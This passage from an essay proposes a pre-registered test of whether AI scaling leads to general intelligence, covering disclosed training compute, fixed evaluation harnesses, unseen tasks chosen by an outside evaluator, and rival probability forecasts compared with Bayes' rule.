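Compute figures would also help show whether OpenAI's steep fall in loss in 2026 was mostly a one-off catch-up, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. If AI-assisted research is the main cause instead, the fall is more likely to continue without a large increase in compute. The two sides could record their predictions for the next loss figure now, but without the compute figures they might still disagree about what the result means.

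An outside group would choose the unseen tasks. Sarma and colleagues recommend test questions that change every month, tasks that software generates during the test, and private test sets with strict limits on access. For a test of general intelligence, the tasks should also include unfamiliar jobs in several fields, and people who need the work done should judge the results. The evaluator would publish every score.

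The new model and the previous one should use the same harness on every task, with the same limits on time, tools and inference compute. A sensible compromise, suggested by ARC Prize's two harnesses, is to use a minimal harness to compare models and a second one that the developer chooses before seeing the tasks. The developer shouldn't be able to change either harness after the first result.

Finally, people on each side would publish a probability for every possible result. Suppose the test has 50 unfamiliar jobs, and a supporter and a critic of scaling give these illustrative forecasts:

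| Share of jobs the model does acceptably | Supporter | Critic | Supporter's view, for a reader who began at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| 10–30% | 35% | 30% | 54% |
| Over 30% | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Everyone could see before the test that a score in the middle would settle almost nothing. If both sides gave nearly the same forecasts for every result, they would know before anyone spent money on the test that it was the wrong one, and they could look for another.

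Much of this is possible already:

| Part of the test | Feasible now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | Yes | Developers use different tokenizers and test sets |
| Disclosed compute | Yes, at least to an evaluator | Companies treat the figures as secret |
| Fixed harness | Yes | Models may need different memory features to do their best |
| Unseen short tasks | Yes | Writing new ones continually and keeping them private |
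| Unseen long tasks and unfamiliar jobs | Only on a small scale | Experts' time, and agreement on what counts as good work |
| Rival probabilities | Yes | Few critics have offered any |

Companies that keep their training compute secret do so by choice. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI described its successful prediction of the model's loss but withheld the training compute, citing competition and safety. A company could confirm an increase in compute without publishing the exact figure. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's training compute, and an evaluator with the same access could confirm that a new model had used at least ten times as much as the last one.

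The long tasks are the hardest to test. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". If a trial gives a model a month to learn a job, companies may release another model before the trial ends. The evaluator should still finish with the original model, because switching halfway would make it unclear which model had learned the job.

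Without waiting for the laboratories to cooperate, forecasters could publish probabilities today for the next flagship model's scores on GDPx and on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal harness, and for whether its developer will reveal the compute. Those tests can't establish whether scaling leads to AGI, but after three or four releases, the forecasts would help distinguish people who could predict progress from those who were only good at explaining it afterwards.
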